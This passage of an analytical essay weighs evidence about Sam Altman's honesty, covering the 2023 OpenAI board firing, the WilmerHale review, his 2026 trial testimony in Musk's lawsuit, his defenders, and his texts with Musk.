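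The directors held merger talks with Anthropic on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know which side had made the first approach. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever remembered Toner as the most supportive director and said none of the others opposed the idea. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Toner testified that the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The directors also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI.

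In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Toner was too close to Anthropic. She asked about Toner's past association with the funder Open Philanthropy and its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. These ties and the October paper give some reason to wonder about Toner's judgment of the two companies, but they are poor evidence that the board fired Altman in order to merge with Anthropic. The merger talks began after he was gone, when the directors were short of people willing to run OpenAI. Sutskever, who had long wanted Altman out, did not want a merger.

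A board that never hears the accused is more likely to get things wrong, so there is good reason to treat its conclusions with some caution. But the number of GPT-4 enhancements the DSB had approved does not depend on whether the board heard from the accused.

### What the staff letter can show

Altman's supporters can point to the letter calling for his return, which nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed. He would have had trouble getting that many signatures if most of his staff had thought he was a liar. The letter is therefore some evidence in his favor, and may show that ordinary employees had not had the experiences Murati describes.

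It does not count for much more than that. Most of the signers had never sat in a board meeting with Altman or compared what he had promised two different executives. They also had strong reasons to sign that had nothing to do with his honesty. The firing came during a tender offer, in which employees could sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. OpenAI also looked likely to collapse. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, refusing would have been lonely and probably pointless.

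Campbell, the former safety employee, signed too. She told the jury she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If the reports were true, staff were hearing one side's account while the board said almost nothing.

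The best reason not to read the letter as a character reference is that Murati and Sutskever signed it, despite their complaints about him.

### The WilmerHale review

Altman agreed to an inquiry as part of the deal for his return. He and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who chaired the new board, set out the arrangements in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. The other board members were the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee the inquiry, interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale.

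WilmerHale's lawyers worked from December 2023 to March 2024. They interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked at the complaints that had reached the old board and at further issues they identified themselves. OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which attributed the firing to a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

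Those last words mean only that the directors didn't have to fire Altman. A board may choose to fire a chief executive even when it isn't obliged to, so the finding is consistent with every incident Toner and McCauley describe. The published summary doesn't address whether Altman said three enhancements had approval, or whether he misquoted McCauley.

WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". That helps the former directors, because it means they fired Altman over candor and were not hiding another reason. In testimony reported by Daily Journal, Altman said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason." The finding concerns why the directors acted and doesn't establish that they were right about him.

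WilmerHale also found that the decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, yet two of the incidents the directors described involve safety reviews. These accounts can both be true if the directors were upset about being misinformed about the reviews, rather than about any danger from GPT-4 itself. Taylor gave a similar explanation in March 2024. He called what happened "simply a breakdown in trust" and said the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

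OpenAI never published a full report. Many employees and executives had expected one, according to The New Yorker's 2026 investigation. Altman told the magazine that directors who joined later received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved disputes this. Zilis testified that what troubled her most about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

Critics also doubt that the inquiry was independent. Taylor and Summers joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, and when he announced his return he thanked them for doing "an incredible amount to support the mission". A person the lawyers interviewed told the Washington Post that WilmerHale had offered no way to share information confidentially. If so, current employees could criticize Altman only without confidentiality, when he had just defeated the board that fired him.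 But neither Taylor nor Summers had been a director during the events under review, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he also said he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

The bigger problem is that readers can't see the evidence, so they have to trust the people who commissioned the inquiry. The review is decent evidence that the old board acted hastily and in good faith, but very weak evidence about whether Altman lied.

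The former directors did not accept the inquiry as final. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in the Economist, based on their experience at OpenAI, that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, rejecting the former directors' account of events and defending Altman.

Taylor defended Altman again at the trial, as OpenAI's first witness. "He's been forthright with me and the other board members," he said, as quoted in Associated Press' *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Taylor has dealt directly with Altman for two and a half years, so his testimony deserves some weight. But he chairs the company that was being sued, and he joined its board only after the incidents that Toner and McCauley describe. Altman also had good reason to be more careful with the new directors, because he had already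 lost his job once over candor. Murati, who went back to working under him, testified that the problems continued after his return. Robertson and colleagues report that she said he put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

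## How do Altman and his defenders answer?

Altman admits to avoiding conflict, but not to lying. He made his fullest admission in a blog post in April 2026, days after the New Yorker investigation and hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes much of the post. Altman wrote that he was "not proud of being conflict-averse", and that this had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI". He also regretted "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board" and apologized to people he had hurt.

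According to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, Altman accepted in the same post that OpenAI was no longer a start-up and needed to "operate in a more predictable way". He had called the New Yorker article "incendiary", but later took the word back, calling it a "bad word choice" after a "tough day".

In the apology, as TheWrap quotes it, Altman names no colleague and no broken promise. But by calling himself "conflict-averse", he has more or less granted that he could leave colleagues with incompatible messages, and that he sometimes chose his words to suit the person in front of him. Someone who hates confrontation may say "sounds good" when he means no, or promise to think about a request and never come back to it. Two people who want opposite things can then each leave his office believing they have won. Altman has not granted that he knew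 the words were false or used them to steer anyone.

Conflict avoidance also can't explain everything his colleagues describe, because Altman evidently avoids only some conflicts. Someone who avoids confrontation does not usually try to remove a director from his board, or bring the head of human resources to his meetings with an executive who has complained about him. In the same post, Altman said he was proud of how firmly he had "held the line" when Musk wanted control of OpenAI.

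### On the witness stand

When Altman testified on 12 May 2026, Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* prints the exchange. Altman said "I believe so", and changed it to yes when Molo pressed him. Asked whether he always told the truth, he eventually said, "I'm sure there is some time in my life when I have not." Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) paraphrases this as an admission to the occasional lie, which makes it sound worse than it was, since hardly anyone could honestly claim to have always told the truth.

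Molo then asked Altman whether he had misled people he did business with. Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo objected that this did not answer the question, and Altman said, "I do not think so." Molo asked whether those people would think so, and Altman said he couldn't answer for them.

Altman was a little more specific about the 2023 firing. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He was denying intent, which leaves open whether what he told the directors was accurate.

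Molo also listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, and asked Altman whether he agreed with what they had said about him under oath. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. This answer is strange because he disagreed with testimony he said he didn't know about, and it spared him from discussing any one incident. "Misunderstandings" could be a good reply to Murati's story about GPT-4 Turbo if Altman also explained what the lawyer had told him, but neither Wang nor The Mendocino Voice reports him doing so.

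Altman offered one argument for doubting that candor was the full reason for his removal. He said the directors "asked me to come back the next morning." People who thought their chief executive was a liar might not want him back within a day. But the company was falling apart by then, and a desperate board may well turn to a man it distrusts. The WilmerHale review also found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately.

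Later in the cross-examination, Molo put the claim to Altman almost word for word, asking whether he tells people things "because you believe that's what they want to hear", even if those things are untrue. Daily Journal prints no reply, so its report shows neither an admission nor a denial. After Molo named more people and government bodies he believed Altman had lied to, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence."

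### Who defends him, and what they know

As the trial began, Paul Graham of Y Combinator defended Altman on X, writing that "Sam is not qualitatively different from other powerful people in SV" (Silicon Valley). He added, "I don't think he's less honest than Elon."

Altman's defenders have a good argument that the head of a start-up spends much of the day persuading investors, recruits and partners who want different things, and that few people in that job would look good if a court published their messages. The Ringer notes that Musk's lawsuit put thousands of texts, emails and diary entries on the public record. Nobody has gathered similar material on a comparison group of chief executives. A hundred interviews and a hostile lawsuit might turn up plenty of damaging material on most of them, in which case the amount gathered on Altman is weak evidence that he is unusual.

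But Graham defends Altman as normal rather than honest, and compares him with the man who was suing him. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, had noticed a similar omission in Graham's earlier posts about Altman's departure from Y Combinator. Graham insisted that nobody had fired Altman but did not say that Altman was trustworthy. Even if Altman is no worse than his peers, ordinary Silicon Valley candor may not have been enough for the unusual job OpenAI's founders gave its board.

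Graham knows Altman first-hand from Loopt and Y Combinator, but he did not sit in OpenAI's meetings. He also has money at stake. Gruber reports, from one unnamed source, that Y Combinator owns about 0.6 percent of OpenAI, which would be worth over $5 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Graham's own stake is probably worth a lot, but Gruber's claim that he personally has billions at stake in OpenAI doesn't follow from that figure, because Graham is only one of Y Combinator's four founders and Gruber does not give his share.

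The same holding embarrassed Altman at the trial. He had told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but under cross-examination he admitted to an indirect stake through Y Combinator, as Tech Brew reports. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called the original statement "only half the truth" in December 2023. Altman may have thought the senators were asking about shares in his own name, but the answer he gave them was still more reassuring than the full one.

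William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, told reporters that the cross-examination was "character assassination" and compared Molo to a rabid dog. Altman's lawyers then filed a brief that complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Savitt was a paid advocate and did not witness the events, but he was partly right about the questioning. Molo went back as far as Loopt, and the judge stopped him from bringing in the New Yorker article and eventually told him he had made his point. "Unsubstantiated" is too strong for the rest, because four former colleagues had testified under oath.

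Among the investors, Satya Nadella of Microsoft has dealt with Altman the most. His company put $13 billion into OpenAI, and when the directors fired Altman, Nadella offered him a job. The offer suggests that years of negotiating with Altman had not put him off, but he also had an enormous investment to protect. In court, in a case where Microsoft was a defendant, Nadella denied having demanded Altman's return. He said Microsoft had wanted clarity from the board and had made contingency plans. But an unnamed Microsoft executive told the New Yorker there was a "small but real chance" that people would eventually remember Altman as a fraudster on the scale of Bernie Madoff.

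Inside OpenAI, Greg Brockman's loyalty may be stronger evidence in Altman's favor than the staff letter or the praise of Bret Taylor, the current chairman. Brockman has worked with Altman since 2015 and resigned within hours of the firing. In 2017, during talks about OpenAI's structure, he and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they did not trust his judgment in the negotiations, and asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". Brockman stayed loyal even after Sutskever wrote the memo. But Brockman was a defendant too, and Sutskever had sent the directors a similar memo about him, so Brockman was hardly a neutral judge of the complaints.

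### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Altman's defenders and critics often agree on roughly what happened but disagree about why. Conflict avoidance, deliberate deception and ordinary negotiation would each produce different evidence.

If Altman mainly avoids conflict, his troublesome statements should be vague. He would say yes without committing himself and put off decisions that will disappoint someone. He would do this mostly when pressed, and often gain nothing from it beyond brief relief from conflict. The dispute over Dario Amodei's conditions for running research fits this pattern very well, since Altman allegedly neither accepted nor refused them, and the resulting quarrel did him no obvious good.

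If Altman was deceiving people deliberately rather than avoiding conflict, his statements should be specific, he should have known they were false, and they should tend to help him get something. His alleged report that McCauley wanted Toner off the board is the best test, because it was specific and he needed votes. Conflict avoidance doesn't explain it, as nobody was pressing him to say what McCauley thought. Toner testified that Altman had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths" to move people where he wanted them, and this incident would be an example if McCauley's denial and Sutskever's account are both right. If Altman only exaggerated McCauley's view, the incident is much weaker evidence of deception.

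It would also help to know whether Altman's mistakes tend to favor him. If he is merely careless, some of them should hurt him, whereas a deceiver's errors should favor him. The record is a poor guide to this, because a colleague collecting evidence has good reason to save the message in which Altman wrongly said a safety review was unnecessary, but not one in which Altman wrongly said it was required.

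The third possibility is that Altman's statements differ because circumstances changed, or because he was bargaining with people who wanted different things. If circumstances changed, there should be a datable event between the two statements, such as a new competitor or a failed fundraising round. If he was bargaining, his commitments should be awkward to combine, but OpenAI should be able to keep them all.

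OpenAI's announcements about Microsoft and Amazon are a useful test because they came on the same day, so plans can't have changed in between. Ordinary bargaining remains a good explanation if OpenAI can keep both agreements, as it says it can. If it can't, it promised one of the companies something it was not free to give.

Altman describes his job as balancing competing demands. In September 2026 he told Fortune's editor that OpenAI faces "all kinds of crazy pressure" and has to "negotiate tense things with governments and with our ecosystem". Sataua (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says Y Combinator taught him how to govern OpenAI* that he wants the company to be "reliable partners to the world", so that others can understand what it will do. The anonymous complaints from Microsoft suggest that he has not yet achieved this.

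The same interview contains decent evidence against the broadest version of the claim. Altman said this was an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, given concerns about AI safety, which some shareholders probably did not want to hear. He also said that he would slow AI development if necessary and tell investors that the decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now". He gives up nothing by saying this until he has to act on it, and it would please people worried about safety. But declining to sell shares to the public is a real decision, and it would be hard for someone who only ever pleased his listeners.

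### "I agree it feels bad"

A text exchange between Altman and Musk shows how much these explanations can overlap. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million when it was a nonprofit. He later texted Altman that OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft were "a bait and switch". Altman answered, "I agree it feels bad."

Daily Journal connects the complaint to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which removed the caps on investors' returns. Wang's report places the texts earlier, when news broke in 2022 that Microsoft was considering more investment, and quotes Altman as writing "this" instead of "it". The date matters a little because Altman testified that Musk had been fine with OpenAI's plans until ChatGPT succeeded, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. If Musk complained before that, Altman's account oversimplifies Musk's attitude.

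When Musk accused him of a swindle, Altman agreed that it felt bad but not that anyone had tricked Musk, though his opening words, "I agree", sound like a confession. He told the jury that he had been trying to calm Musk down, because Musk "would get very upset" when OpenAI did well.

Other testimony from Altman gives this explanation some support. He said that after Musk attacked OpenAI online in 2020, he took advice from Shivon Zilis on how to engage Musk so that "he wouldn't bash us on Twitter as much", so he had tried to manage Musk's temper before. But the explanation also helped Altman in court, where the alternative was that he had agreed with the accusation at the center of the lawsuit. It required him to say that he had chosen his words for their effect on the listener, which is much of what his former colleagues complain about.

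This does not mean that Altman lied. He could have wanted to calm Musk and also sincerely thought the situation felt bad for an early donor. Most people have said something like this to an upset friend or customer.

Altman also brought up equity in the for-profit business. According to Wang, he reminded Musk that he had turned down an earlier offer from OpenAI. Daily Journal reports that Altman made an offer in the text itself, and that Molo asked whether it was a bribe. Both accounts could be right if Altman mentioned the old offer and renewed it. Giving a disgruntled early backer a share of the business can be an ordinary way to settle a grievance, and "bribe" was Molo's word, used in a question over the defense's objection.

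On the separate question of whether Musk's grievance was justified, Altman testified that he and his co-founders had never promised to avoid a for-profit structure, and that they dropped the profit caps only after they changed their minds about what OpenAI needed to compete. Sutskever agreed that there had been no promise to remain a nonprofit. He has a large stake in OpenAI, but he had just told the same jury that Altman lied, so he was not simply protecting Altman.

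Altman's text to Musk is good evidence that he will respond to an accusation with sympathy without addressing its substance. Because it went only to Musk, it cannot show that Altman told anyone else the opposite, and it cannot show what he privately thought of the complaint. A message to Nadella or Brockman from the same week would help with both. If Altman had told them that Musk was talking nonsense, "I agree" would look much less innocent.
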